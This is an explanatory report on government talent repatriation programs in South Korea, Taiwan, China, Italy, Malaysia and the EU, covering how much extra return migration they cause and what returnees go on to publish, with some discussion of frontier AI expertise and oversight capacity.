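# Do state talent repatriation programs shift where frontier AI expertise and oversight capacity concentrate?

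## What is a state talent repatriation program, and how does one work?

A talent repatriation program is a government program that offers money, jobs or legal privileges to skilled nationals or former nationals abroad if they return to work at home. South Korea began paying the moving costs of its American-trained scientists in 1968, Taiwan's government followed with travel subsidies and job placement in the early 1970s, and Italy and Malaysia now run programs too. China's programs are the largest and most studied, and the best known is the Thousand Talents Program, which began in 2008. Much of the evidence on what such programs achieve comes from its branch for scientists under 40, Young Thousand Talents (YTT).

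Most of these programs cover all of science and engineering, but South Korea's newest covers only artificial intelligence. According to Money Today's *15 billion won per person, come back to Korea* (2026), the science ministry wants to bring home 20 Korean AI experts starting in 2027, at up to 1.5 billion won a year each (the translated headline misplaces the decimal point). Officials behind such a plan are betting that a few well-chosen returnees can change a country's position in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. There is far less research on whether returnees also change which governments can examine and regulate those models.

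In a repatriation program, the state identifies people it wants and pays them to move. Ordinary immigration policy sets the conditions on which foreigners may enter, live and work in a country, and mostly leaves them to find their own reason to come. In company recruitment, a firm spends its own money for its own purposes, as when the phone maker Xiaomi reportedly offered about 10 million yuan a year to Luo Fuli, a key researcher on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2.

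Some programs are not limited to returning nationals or run entirely by the state. YTT accepted applicants of any nationality, although Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* noted that few non-Chinese researchers took part. In the Korean plan, the money is public but companies do the hiring. The ministry puts 25 billion won a year into the state-run Korea Development Bank, which invests it in AI firms, and the firms then look for the experts.

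In this report, a returnee is a researcher who studied or worked abroad and then moved back to their country of origin, with or without a state program. Most people who go home do so without an elite award. According to Chinese education ministry figures in Xinhua's *Going home, young sci-tech returnees plug into China's innovation drive* (2026), 535,600 people returned from study overseas in 2025, and 6.44 million of the 7.43 million who finished their studies abroad between 1978 and 2024 have gone back. These figures cover students of every subject and level. By comparison, *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, from Stanford's China economy center (SCCEI), summarizes a study that followed 399 people who took the award in YTT's first four cohorts.

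### From an offer to an examiner

For repatriation to shift frontier AI expertise and oversight, a government must make an offer, a scientist abroad must accept it and return, research at home must improve, the country must gain frontier AI expertise, and its government must gain people able to examine AI systems. Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

Some successful candidates do not return. Zhuji, a small city in Zhejiang province, reported in October 2022 that more than 200 people had applied for talent programs and that only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had come back to China, according to Reuters' *China quietly recruits overseas chip talent as US tightens curbs* (2023).

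Even when the scientist does return, the offer may not be the reason. Additionality is the part of observed returns that would not have happened without the program, and the eligibility rules leave room for doubt about it. China's current award for young scientists from overseas is the Excellent Young Scientists Fund (Overseas), which the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) runs. NSFC's 2026 call for applications, *国家自然科学基金优秀青年科学基金项目（海外）项目指南*, allowed people to apply even if they had already returned to work in China since 1 January 2025. Some of them may have moved in the hope of winning the award, but others had plainly decided to return without it.

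Returnees' research can stall if they lack resources at home. Sunwoong Kim's study of American-trained Korean academics, *From Brain Drain to Brain Competition* (2010), found that in the 1950s and 1960s the Korean government had trouble placing even people whose scholarships required them to return. Many ended up working outside their field or went back to the United States.

A repatriation program can also improve a country's science without adding frontier AI expertise. The Chinese awards for young scientists span the natural sciences and engineering, and one of the 2026 recruitment notices comes from a university college devoted to low-carbon technology. A country could bring home several hundred excellent chemists and nobody who has trained a large model. A country can also gain expertise through retention, the share of its own graduates who work there, including those who never left.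 Retention can rise while the number of returnees stays flat, so the two have to be counted separately. Counts also depend on how researchers' origin is defined. The AI talent counts treat researchers as Chinese-origin if their undergraduate degree is from China, whatever their citizenship, while some other studies infer origin from surnames.

The last step, turning returnees' expertise into oversight capacity, is the longest. Oversight capacity is a government's ability to test frontier AI systems, understand the results and act on them. It requires people, access to the models, computing power and legal authority. Some governments have set up a public AI safety or security institute to test advanced models and develop methods for doing so. Returnees can supply only the people, and only if the state can call on them. The Korean plan places its experts in companies that build models, and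 the government will gain examiners if some of them later join it or agree to advise it.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea turned to repatriation when it was poor and losing its best students. After the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, growing numbers went to American universities and did not come back. Kim gives two reasons: until 1967 Korean income per head was about 11 per cent of the American level, even after adjusting for prices, and Korean laboratories had little to offer a new PhD. Hahzoong Song surveyed 790 Korean scientists and engineers with American doctorates, some still in the United States and some back home. *Reversal of Korean Brain Drain* reports that 84 per cent of those who finished before 1970 had stayed in America.

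From 1968 the Korean government paid moving expenses for returning scientists and living costs for visiting ones. It also gave students grants that required them to come home afterwards, though some did not. Song thought the payments helped the recipients but were too weak to change where anyone chose to live, and most of the visitors went back to the United States when their stays ended. Later cohorts behaved differently, and only 32 per cent of those who finished their studies between 1980 and 1987 stayed in the United States. The Korean economy had grown a great deal by then, so it is hard to credit the program with the change.

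In 1990 the South Korean government stopped paying moving expenses, having accepted that travel costs did not determine whether researchers returned, and put more into temporary visits. In 1994 it started Brain Pool, which let universities and public institutes hire overseas-trained Koreans on one-year terms, for up to three years, so that mid-career people could try out the country before committing. Korean officials were experimenting with part-time and short-term ties, an arrangement that later caused much trouble between China and the United States.

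The political scientist Bang-Soon Yoon (1992), in *Reverse brain drain in South Korea*, called the Korean effort a "state-led model" and saw a further motive in it. Yoon argued that an alliance with researchers helped consolidate strong presidential power without threatening it politically.

Taiwan's approach relied more on jobs and neighbourhoods. Its National Youth Council kept a database of emigrants, advertised jobs overseas, subsidised travel and found temporary placements for people considering a return, according to Migration Information Source's *Brain Drain and Gain*. Taiwan Today reported small travel allowances of $400 for a scholar returning permanently from Europe or the American East Coast and $200 for one returning from the West Coast. Those who taught at public colleges also received pay and an air ticket.

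In 1980 Taiwan's government opened the Hsinchu Science-based Industrial Park, with financial incentives for technology companies and subsidized Western-style housing meant to attract Taiwanese living overseas. By 2000 the park's companies employed 102,000 people, of whom only 4,108 were returned migrants, but American-educated Taiwanese had started 113 of its 289 companies. According to Migration Information Source, the park worked only because Taiwan already had a growing economy and demand for the returnees' skills.

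### China's programs

China began running talent programs in the 1990s. Early programs listed by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) include the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Hundred Talents Program of 1994 and the Chang Jiang Scholars awards of 1998, which fund university professorships. The Thousand Talents Program followed in 2008. CSET lists long-term and short-term tracks for established researchers, a track for entrepreneurs and the youth branch. It dates the youth branch to 2008 as well, but Physics World says it was founded in 2010. The first awardees came in 2011. SCCEI counted more than 200 recruitment programs launched by China, most of them less prominent than these.

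Thousand Talents ran in the open for about a decade, until Beijing stopped promoting it in 2018 amid American investigations of scientists. CSET now marks its branches as "absorbed" into other programs. Reuters, which reviewed over 500 government documents from 2019 to 2023 and spoke to three people who knew the scheme, found that the government revived the effort under a new name two years after it stopped promoting Thousand Talents. The main replacement is Qiming, or "Enlightenment", under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It recruits in fields including sensitive ones such as semiconductors, typically offers signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and publishes no list of awardees. Reuters could not establish how many people it has recruited. A report by the Japan Science and Technology Agency, JST (2023), also names the Enlightenment Plan among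 China's schemes for attracting talent from overseas.

Despite official secrecy, recruiters advertised Qiming on LinkedIn and the Chinese site Zhihu, and one headhunting firm promised "diamonds, bags, cars, and houses" to anyone who recommended a winning candidate. Provinces and cities also run their own programs. Zhejiang's Kunpeng Plan aimed to recruit 200 technology experts in five years and had recruited 48 by June 2022. The city of Wenzhou was prepared to spend as much as 200 million yuan on a single Kunpeng recruit, including the personal reward, start-up money and housing. Strider, a company that sells intelligence on such recruitment, reports in *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan* that Beijing's city government has proposed a "New Thousand Talents Program" for 1,000 top scientists.

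### One award, step by step

The youth programs are the clearest example of how an award works because their rules are public. *青年海外高层次人才引进工作细则* (2016), the Thousand Talents office's working rules for recruiting young scientists from overseas, sets out the procedure for YTT. A notice to employers, *2016年"千人计划"青年项目申报工作须知* (2016), gives more detail for that year's round. NSFC's current fund has almost the same terms.

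| | Young Thousand Talents, 2016 | Excellent Young Scientists Fund (Overseas), 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 40 or under | Born on or after 1 January 1986 |
| Research work abroad after the doctorate | 3 years without a break | 36 months without a break |
| Applicants already back in China | Returned within the past year | Returned since 1 January 2025 |
| Research grant from the central government | 1 to 3 million yuan | 1 to 3 million yuan, over 3 years |
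| Commitment | Full-time in China for at least 3 years | Full-time in China for at least 3 years, after resigning any job abroad |

A 37-year-old engineer with a research post in a German laboratory, for example, must first find a host, since nobody can win the award without one. Hosts also look for candidates. In April 2026, the China-UK Low Carbon College invited applicants through Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Call for Applications 2026 NSFC Excellent Young Scientists Fund Program (Overseas)* (2026). If the engineer and host agree, they sign an employment contract or a letter of intent. She can then fill in the online application, in Chinese or English, with her passport details, work history and a pledge that the information is true. The university checks the application and submits it to NSFC. The 2026 deadline was 15 June.

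Employers have much of the responsibility in this arrangement. CSET (2023), summarizing its translations of nine Chinese program documents, describes the same division of labor in YTT, where institutions such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences had to identify the people they wanted and apply on their behalf. In 2016, an employer that vetted its candidates badly risked a warning or the loss of its right to apply. Employers also have reasons to take part. The Low Carbon College advertises that its 26 full-time faculty members have won a total of more than 40 talent awards, and the city of Huzhou has offered employers up to 1.5 million yuan for a recommended candidate who gets into Qiming.

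Selection under the YTT rules took two rounds. Outside experts first reviewed the applications by post. In 2016, an application included up to five representative works and three letters of recommendation from experts abroad. A panel then interviewed the candidates and drew up a list. The office made the names public so that others could object, sent disputed cases back to experts, and passed the rest to the program's leading group for approval. The panel also set each winner's research grant, between 1 and 3 million yuan, based on field and ability.

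Winners receive more than a research grant. The central government gives them between $146,000 and $438,000 for research, at the exchange rate in a notice from the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, NUAA (2026). That university also promises winners a personal subsidy of 1 million yuan, which it attributes to national and provincial support. Shanghai Jiao Tong University at least matches the state's research grant and adds a tenure-track associate professorship, the right to supervise doctoral students, furnished faculty housing and help with schools for their children.

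Local bonuses can exceed the central government's personal payment. South China Normal University's 2024 call listed 1 to 3 million yuan for research and 500,000 for living costs from the state, plus another 500,000 and 250,000 from Guangdong province, for a total of 2.25 to 4.25 million yuan. The university offers salary, housing subsidy and start-up funds on top of this, negotiated case by case. In nearby Shenzhen, YTT winners automatically qualified for class B of the city's Peacock Plan, according to *主要人才项目简介*, a guide to the talent schemes open to newcomers there. Class B carried a bonus of 2 million yuan, four times the personal payment from Beijing.

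In return, our engineer must give up her German post once she learns she has won and work full-time in China for at least three years. She may hold only one national talent award of the same rank. The call doesn't specify a research topic. The stated aim is to let her choose her own direction, so she could spend the grant on AI safety or on catalysts.

### Why part-time posts caused the trouble

Thousand Talents also had a short-term track that required at least two months a year in China, compared with nine on the long-term track, under a contract of at least three years. The central government paid short-term researchers 500,000 yuan instead of 1 million, and Guangdong also halved its supplement for them. Candidates were normally 55 or under and had the standing of a full professor abroad or held a senior post at a well-known company.

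The short-term track suited the people least likely to resign from their university posts. Two months fit within an American university's summer break, so a professor with a large laboratory, a mortgage and children at school could take the contract without moving house. It let the Chinese side cheaply get some of the time of scientists who would never have returned permanently.

The short-term contract also left that scientist with two employers. A US agency that funds a professor's research has an interest in knowing who else pays the professor. The Chinese rules also required the contract to settle who would own the intellectual property from the work. If the scientist was developing the same ideas in both laboratories, two institutions could have a claim to them. US officials told Reuters that recruiting talent in the United States is legal, but that researchers on federal grants may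 break the law if they share proprietary information, violate export controls or fail to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. Disclosure became the main point of dispute, and undisclosed posts of this kind drew much of the attention of the China Initiative, the US Justice Department's 2018 to 2022 campaign against economic espionage and hidden ties to China.

A full-time returnee raises few of these problems, because there is no second employer to inform. The youth awards were meant for full-time returnees from the start. YTT required full-time work in China, and neither it nor the current NSFC fund counts time abroad during which the applicant was also paid by a Chinese institution. Keeping ties both in China and abroad still appeals to some people, though. Reuters found that some Chinese semiconductor experts who feared US investigations, or feared losing opportunities abroad, were offered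 work at Chinese chip companies' overseas operations instead. One person said it was "safer to have one foot in China, one foot out."

### Tax breaks, relocation grants and a visa

Italy offers tax breaks. A scientist or lecturer who moves there after a substantial period abroad owes income tax on only a tenth of their earnings, according to a staff notice from Magna Graecia University of Catanzaro (2026). Other returning workers fall under a separate, less generous regime, and nobody may claim both in the same year. In that second regime, the taxable share can drop to 40 per cent for a worker with young children, according to Arletti Partners' *New Regime for Returning Workers* (2026). Arletti Partners also reports that the tax agency has clarified that a person can qualify while working remotely for a foreign employer, so Italy may gain a resident and a taxpayer without gaining any research.

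Governments can also easily change tax terms. Italy's tax regime for returning workers took its present form in December 2023, and parliament amended it through Law 132 of 2025, the country's law on artificial intelligence (Agenzia delle Entrate, 2026). A dossier from the Italian Senate (2026) describes a further decree changing it. People planning a move several years ahead therefore cannot be sure which version will apply.

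Malaysia's Returning Expert Programme, which began in 2001, gives a citizen a flat 15 per cent tax on employment income for five years. Applicants must work in a listed field and must have earned no employment income in Malaysia for at least 36 months beforehand, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Malaysia Tax Agency Issues Public Ruling on Individual Income Tax Incentives* (2026). A foreign spouse and children may get permanent residence, according to the law firm Skrine's *The deadline for applying for income tax incentive*, though immigration officials decide case by case.

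Someone who returns late in the year may pay less tax under the ordinary scale than at the flat rate, according to Wolters Kluwer (2026). The agency in charge approved 6,969 of the 11,068 applications it received between 2011 and May 2024, by the minister's figures in Free Malaysia Today's *63% of 'returning expert' applications approved since 2011* (2024). The Sun Malaysia reports that just over 1,200 people came home through the programme over the most recent five years, out of an estimated 2.43 million Malaysians living abroad.

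The European Commission launched the "Choose Europe" scheme in May 2025 to attract scientists affected by the Trump administration's research cuts, according to Agence Europe's *Call for proposals for research projects aimed at attracting talented scientists* (2026). It is open to people moving from outside the EU whether or not they have lived in the EU before, so it counts as repatriation only for the Europeans among them. Its core is laboratory funding. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists based on their proposals, has doubled the extra sum a grant winner can claim for moving to Europe, from €1 million to €2 million, according to EU-Büro's *ERC Doubles Additional Funding for Researchers Moving to Europe* (2025). In June 2026 the ERC also invited bids for about 30 larger grants of up to €7 million each.

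The numbers so far are small but rising. In the latest round of ERC grants for senior researchers, 13 winners were based outside Europe, nine of them in the United States, against four the year before. EUbusiness reports that seven of the 13 took the relocation money. In the round for early-career researchers, 21 winners were based outside Europe, 20 of them in the United States, up from 11, according to the ERC. These figures cover all academic fields, and winning a grant does not mean that a researcher has moved.

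South Korea now has two schemes. "Brain to Korea" aims to attract 2,000 overseas scientists of any nationality by 2030. The first 85 individual projects went to researchers from 20 countries, and each can receive up to 350 million won a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Attract 2,000 Outstanding Overseas Scientists by 2030* (2026). The AI plan is much narrower but offers much more per person, 1.5 billion won (roughly $1.1 million) a year. That sum must cover both salary and research costs, and the ministry may still change the amount and the number of people. It is still less than Xiaomi reportedly offered Luo Fuli in salary alone. Money Today expects the outcome to depend on what companies add in pay, research conditions and computing power. This is probably right, since a Korean expert at an American laboratory would be giving up all three.

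China's K visa, which took effect in October 2025, is an immigration policy, though it is often mentioned alongside the talent programs. It is for young foreign specialists in science and technology, and Times Higher Education's *China unveils new visa to lure young science and tech specialists* says it offers more flexible rules on entry, validity and length of stay. Semafor contrasted it with Washington's decision, at about the same time, to raise the price of visas for skilled workers as much as fifty-fold. The visa does not include a salary or a laboratory, and The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) makes clear that research grants for foreigners are a separate offer.

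China's K visa is for foreigners, so a Chinese citizen working in California doesn't need one. It might matter to a Chinese-born scientist who has become an American citizen, because Chinese law treats that person as a foreigner. The talent programs already offered visas to such people. According to the Shenzhen guide, a Thousand Talents recruit on the long-term track with a foreign passport could get permanent residence or a multiple-entry visa valid for two to five years, and so could the recruit's foreign spouse and children.

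## Do the incentives bring back people who would have stayed away?

Governments tend to judge a talent program by its number of participants. YTT offered awards to more than 3,500 young researchers between 2011 and 2017, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says*. A count like this overstates additionality, the number of people who returned because of the program.

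If 100 of a country's scientists abroad would go home in a normal year and an offer raises the number to 140, the offer has multiplied the return rate by R = 1.4. All 140 may claim the award, but only 40 of them, about 29%, moved because of it. In general, the share of returns that an offer caused is 1 − 1/R. An offer that doubles the return rate causes half of the returns, and one that raises it by 10% causes only about 9% of them. The smaller R is, the more the state pays for each additional scientist. At R = 1.4, if everyone who returns claims an award of 1 million yuan, the state spends 3.5 million yuan for each person the offer moved.

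The arithmetic is easy once R is known, but nobody can observe what participants would have done without the offer. Estimating R requires comparing them with similar people who did not get an offer.

### Who takes the Chinese offer

The best-known study of YTT recruitment has no such group. In *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful...?* (*Science*, 2023), Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang compared 399 scientists who accepted an award with 73 who turned one down. Among early-career scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames, accepters ranked around the top 15 per cent for publications before their return and decliners around the top 10 per cent, according to SCCEI. Decliners had published 2.93 papers a year, against 2.39 for accepters.

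The difference in their jobs was much larger. Of the decliners, 89 per cent held faculty posts abroad, compared with 14 per cent of the accepters. Decliners also had about $30,000 a year in research grants, compared with about $4,400 for accepters. A typical decliner already ran a laboratory, while a typical accepter worked in somebody else's and could get their own by moving to China. The award therefore attracted able people who were not yet established abroad, but mostly failed to bring back established researchers.

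We can learn a good deal from this comparison about whom the money attracts, but not how many accepters would have gone home without it, because everyone compared had an offer. The accepters were in a weaker position abroad, and a postdoc with no faculty job in sight is easier to persuade with a grant but also more likely to go home without one. The comparison also excludes people who never applied, probably including the most settled scientists abroad.

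*Economic Incentives and the Quality of Return Migrant Scholars* (2020) comes closer to a causal estimate. It covers 953 people who joined 24 leading Chinese mathematics departments between 2000 and 2017. The share of new Chinese hires with a doctorate from one of the world's top 50 mathematics departments outside China rose from 5.8 per cent before the first YTT awards in 2011 to 16.2 per cent from 2011 on. Nearly all of the increase came in the C9 League, a group of nine elite universities, where the share rose about fourfold to almost 30 per cent. In the other departments it rose from about 5 to 7.4 per cent.

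If the award caused the whole increase, R would be about 2.8 and nearly two in three of these hires would be additional. That is probably close to a ceiling. The study compares years before and after 2011 and has no comparison group of overseas mathematicians whom the program passed over, so the estimate could include the effects of anything else that changed at about that time. Adjusting for economic growth, research funding and the growing number of Chinese people studying abroad hardly changed the result, but it is hard to adjust for a university president's decision to start recruiting abroad. The study also measures where new hires trained. If a mathematician with a Princeton doctorate was going back to China anyway, and the award steered her to Peking University instead of a less famous university, her hiring would count as a success for the program although China had gained nobody.

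Returns to China were also rising steeply for many reasons. SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarizes a 2026 working paper by Shihang Ru and colleagues, who tracked the affiliations of authors in elite scientific journals and inferred Chinese ethnicity from names. They counted 31 scientists moving back in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. They did not separate award winners from everyone else, so their figures can't show how much any program contributed. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have isolated a Chinese program's contribution in this way.

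In principle, researchers could compare people who narrowly qualified for the YTT with people who narrowly missed out. The age limit excluded some people who were barely older than those who could apply, and the selection panel must have turned down some candidates who were almost as good as the winners. Researchers would need to find the people who missed out and learn where they ended up. Economists have done roughly this in Malaysia and Italy.

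### Malaysia's unpublished threshold

*Global Migration of Talent and Tax Incentives* (Del Carpio, Ozden and colleagues, 2016) studies Malaysia's Returning Expert Programme in the form it took from January 2011. Besides the flat income tax, the programme let returnees buy two cars tax-free. Malaysia's taxes on imported cars are among the highest in the world, and the paper estimates that the car exemption was worth about 7 per cent of the average returnee's income over five years, compared with 4 per cent for the income tax cut.

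TalentCorp, the agency in charge, decided applications mainly by how long the applicant had worked abroad. In 2011 and 2012 the threshold was two years for someone with a PhD, four for someone with a master's degree and six for someone with a bachelor's. Applicants couldn't time their applications to fall just above the threshold, because TalentCorp did not publish it, usually allowed about six months' leeway, and sometimes approved people who fell short. Among applicants who already had a job offer in Malaysia, the approval rate jumped from about 44 per cent just below the threshold to 96 per cent just above it.

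Applicants just above and just below the threshold had nearly the same careers, so if those just above it returned more often, approval was the likely cause. Del Carpio and colleagues divided the jump in the return rate at the threshold by the jump in the approval rate, a method called fuzzy regression discontinuity. TalentCorp kept no record of whether rejected applicants went home, so the researchers phoned them up to three times each and looked up the rest on LinkedIn. Their final sample had 1,654 applicants.

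For applicants with a job offer, approval raised the chance of returning by about 40 percentage points (reported as "40 percent" in the paper's abstract), and by 60 to 70 points in some estimates. Only 322 applicants had an offer and TalentCorp rejected 74 of them, so the 40-point estimate is compatible with effects from roughly 8 to 72 points. For applicants without an offer, the effect was about 3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

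Del Carpio and colleagues attribute the contrast to what each applicant knew. Someone with an offer can compare two salaries, and a tax break may persuade them to return. Someone who applies before finding a job, as four in five applicants did, has probably decided to go home for reasons that have little to do with pay, and will go whether or not TalentCorp approves.

The effect across all applicants was modest. Of those TalentCorp rejected, 64 per cent returned anyway. Del Carpio and colleagues estimate that approval raised this to 75 per cent, assuming an effect of 57 points for people with job offers and none for the rest. R is then about 1.17, and 15 in every 100 returns would not have happened without approval. Their lower estimate of 40 points reduces this to about 11 in 100.

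The program still roughly paid for itself, because the additional returnees earned so much. Around 80 per cent of those who returned under it had incomes in Malaysia's top 1 per cent. The net effect on public finances ranged from a loss of $6,900 per applicant to a gain of $4,200, depending on the estimate of how many people returned because of the program. Most of the cost falls in the first five years, when the government forgoes tax from people who would have returned anyway, while the extra revenue arrives over about thirty years. These figures exclude any benefits to the returnees' colleagues or firms.

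### Italy's birthday rule

In December 2010 Italy introduced a tax break for returning graduates that exempted 70 per cent of men's earnings and 80 per cent of women's from income tax. It raised the average beneficiary's take-home pay by 43 per cent. Claimants needed a university degree and had to be born on or after 1 January 1969. *Tax Incentives and Return Migration* (Bassetto and Ippedico, 2026) uses these two conditions to compare several groups.

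The researchers first compared the change in returns among graduates born from 1969 on with the change among graduates born earlier. Younger Italians might have been coming home in greater numbers for other reasons, such as the euro crisis, so the researchers subtracted the same younger-versus-older difference among people who had only finished high school and could not claim the tax break. This triple-difference design would give the wrong answer only if something else had drawn home young graduates in particular. To check for such a shock, the researchers looked at Spaniards in Germany. Spain had been through a similar recession but had no tax break for young graduates, and young Spanish graduates showed no comparable increase in departures from Germany.

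Judging by Italy's own migration records, the tax break raised the return rate of eligible emigrants by about 39 per cent. Bassetto and Ippedico conclude that about a quarter of the eligible people who returned after 2010 would otherwise have stayed away, which puts R between 1.3 and 1.4.

They also followed every Italian in the German social security records and found a smaller proportional effect. The yearly chance of leaving rose by 0.35 percentage points from a base of 2.67 per cent, so R would be about 1.13 and only 12 in 100 departures would be additional. The German figure is probably too low because the researchers assumed that working-age Italians who vanished from the register had gone home. Some of them must have moved to a third country or stopped working, which inflates the number of ordinary departures. But any estimate of additionality depends on an accurate count of the people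 who would have returned anyway, and the Italian records miss many emigrants who never register as living abroad.

For an illustrative 4,000 beneficiaries, Bassetto and Ippedico estimate that the tax break would cost the treasury a net €181 million by the fifth year and break even around the twenty-fifth. By year 30, their central estimate is a surplus of €107 million, with a range from a €97 million loss to a €312 million gain. They assume that half of the additional returnees leave again when the tax break ends, based on similar schemes for foreigners in the Netherlands and Denmark, where between 50 and 75 per cent left.

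Based on a survey of applicants, Del Carpio and colleagues assumed that only 1 per cent of returnees would leave Malaysia each year. If they left at the rate assumed for Italians, the Malaysian program would probably lose money.

### Whether scientists respond in the same way

Few people in either study were scientists, and only 7 per cent of the Malaysian applicants had a PhD. Italy's separate tax break for researchers, which dates from 2004, is more relevant. Creanza's *‘Returning Brains’* uses data on 90 per cent of Italian faculty from 2000 to 2020. Scholars who qualified for the tax break rose from 2 to 12.5 per cent of all university hires, while hires from abroad who did not qualify rose by less than 2 percentage points.

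The tax break probably did bring people in. The incentive was large, saving a professor on €120,000 about €45,700 a year in 2011. The figures are shares of hiring, and Italian universities were under hiring freezes and strict limits on replacing staff for much of the period. When domestic hiring shrinks, the share from abroad can grow without anyone extra arriving. But that should also have raised the share of hires who were based abroad and did not qualify, which barely moved. The scheme was not selective, and about a third of beneficiaries were less productive than the average of the academic group they joined. Creanza estimates the tax forgone at around €1 billion between 2004 and 2019, most of it on researchers outside universities.

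Grants seem to have less effect than tax breaks of this size. Marco Seeber and colleagues (2025) studied the EU's Marie Curie Career Integration Grant, which was meant to help experienced researchers settle in a European country, and compared winners from 2011 to 2013 with unsuccessful applicants. Winners had an 8.2 per cent higher chance of settling long-term in the host country, according to *Does a career grant actually stop brain drain?* (2026), a blog post about the paper. The grant's true effect may be smaller, because reviewers had rated the winners' proposals more highly, and stronger scientists may find it easier to stay anywhere.

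The grant mattered most to people without tenure, to social scientists and others in the "soft" sciences, and to those joining lower-ranked institutions. It also mattered less to people returning to their own country, the group repatriation programs target, than to other recipients. Returning nationals may already have had good reasons to settle, so that a grant changed little for them, just as approval changed little for Malaysians who applied without a job offer.

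### What else brings people home

*Economic Incentives and the Quality of Return Migrant Scholars* cites a 2011 study by the economists John Gibson and David McKenzie, which found that family and lifestyle weighed more heavily than pay in the return decisions of very highly skilled people. Patrick Gaulé's 2014 study of foreign faculty in American chemistry departments found that they responded strongly to economic conditions in their home countries. Young faculty and new PhDs were the most likely to return, so a repatriation program may have only a few years to bring someone back.

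Those are also the years in which scientists want their own laboratory. Wang told Axios that the YTT returnees had not had the chance to lead groups in the United States or Europe, and that the program made them independent. His explanation fits the fact that only 14 per cent of accepters had faculty posts. It also fits *Career choices in academia* (Janger and Nowotny, 2013), a survey experiment in which academics chose between hypothetical jobs. Early-career researchers valued early independence combined with the prospect of tenure, as well as good salaries, strong colleagues and access to outside grants. The experiment covered academics in general, few of whom may have been thinking of going home, so it shows what makes a job attractive but not how much that matters compared with homesickness or ageing parents.

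Funding is hard to separate from independence because a scientist can't run a laboratory without money. The Chinese awards offer both, so it is impossible to tell from acceptances alone whether a larger personal bonus would have brought anyone else. Someone held back mainly by the lack of a faculty job might have come for the professorship without a bonus. YTT returnees published more after their return than similar scientists who stayed abroad, largely because they had more money and bigger teams, so the promise of resources was real.

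There is less evidence on visas. About 16 per cent of the Malaysian applicants had a foreign spouse. The program offered these spouses permanent residence, which Malaysia seldom grants, but Del Carpio and colleagues could not put a value on that benefit. Visas also affect how easily people can reverse a return. An Italian who leaves Munich for Milan can go back the following year, but one who leaves Boston may lose the right to work there, so a cautious person might stay even if the pay in Milan were better. Since 2018, fear of investigation has given Chinese scientists in the United States another reason to return.

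### What this means for elite AI researchers

These results are hard to extend to the people who build frontier AI, who can earn far more than the people studied. The Italians in Germany who responded to the tax break earned roughly €50,000 to €75,000 a year. The Malaysian applicants averaged about $120,000 abroad after adjusting for prices. Beijing's personal payment of 500,000 yuan to a YTT winner would be less than three weeks of the salary Xiaomi reportedly offered Luo Fuli.

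Bassetto and Ippedico found that a 1 per cent rise in take-home pay in the home country increased returns by about 0.9 per cent. Spread over the three years that a winner must stay, 500,000 yuan adds under 2 per cent to a salary like Luo's. As a rough estimate, if the same relationship held at that level, one or two of every 100 returnees would have stayed away without the award. Adding Shenzhen's bonus of 2 million yuan would raise that to about seven. The relationship may well not hold so far from where it was measured, but it would have to be many times stronger for a fixed award to matter much to someone on that salary.

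Very high earners respond to money when the sums are in proportion to their pay. In the Italian study, a given rise in take-home pay had a larger effect on people in the upper half of the earnings distribution, and earlier studies found that star footballers and the most successful inventors move between countries in response to tax rates. A tax exemption, unlike a fixed bonus, grows with salary, so Italy's approach should work better than China's for the highest-paid researchers. Since December 2023, however, Italy has capped the earnings that qualify at €600,000, so the benefit is small relative to the pay of a researcher earning several million.

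Where people live now also matters. Almost all of the Italian response came from other European countries. For Italians in the United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, the estimated effect was zero, with a narrow margin of error. Bassetto and Ippedico point to distance, visa rules and US taxation of citizens and green card holders on their worldwide income, which removes much of the benefit of a foreign tax break. An award paid as a grant would only partly avoid the tax problem, since a personal bonus may also count as income.

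State money has a better chance of attracting AI researchers who don't yet command high salaries. Machine learning doctoral students and postdocs who want to stay in academia are in much the same position as the scientists who accepted YTT awards, with good records but no laboratories. A professorship and a research grant could decide where they work, and some of them will later be among the leaders of the field. A government that recruits them at this stage does so before companies make them offers, but it may lose them to those companies later.

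## What happens to research output after scientists return?

Most scientists who accepted a YTT award had been working in other people's laboratories abroad, and the Chinese government hoped they would do better running their own. Two teams have tracked award winners' publications to see whether they did. A third has tracked everyone who moved back to China and published in leading journals, with or without an award. There is good evidence that the winners became independent scientists, but much less agreement on how much extra research China got as a result.

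### Winners and the peers who stayed abroad

Shi, Liu and Wang compared people who accepted the award with people who declined it, and also looked at what the accepters did next. They matched each returnee with similar scientists who could have qualified for the award but stayed at universities abroad. According to HKU Business School (2023), where Wang works, the matched scientists had earned doctorates in the same field from the same university at about the same time, and had very similar early publication and citation records.

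After moving, the returnees published 27 per cent more papers than their matched peers, according to SCCEI, and they still published more when Shi and colleagues counted only high-impact journals. Returnees published slightly fewer papers as first author but 144 per cent more as last author.

In the laboratory sciences, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last author runs the laboratory, chose the problem and found the money. A postdoc in Boston who opens a laboratory in Hefei therefore moves from first author to last, behind her own students. A jump in last authorships is good evidence that the award gave people independence, but weaker evidence that it made them more productive, because the last author gets credit for work that many other people did.

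When Shi and colleagues then controlled for funding and team size, the ratio of last-authored papers dropped from 2.4 to 1.4, so these resources account for roughly 70 per cent of the returnees' lead. In total publications, the returnees "barely outperformed" their counterparts abroad, according to the paper, as quoted by Inside Higher Ed. Wang told the outlet that the finding reflected both the strength of China's programs and weak science funding in the United States and Europe, where young researchers find it increasingly hard to get grants.

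The award offered resources, so this doesn't mean it failed. But a grant of 3 million yuan to an equally able scientist who had never left Shanghai might have produced just as many papers, and Shi and colleagues did not make that comparison. Not all of the returnees' extra papers add to China's research output, because many of the students in the new laboratories would otherwise have published with another Chinese professor.

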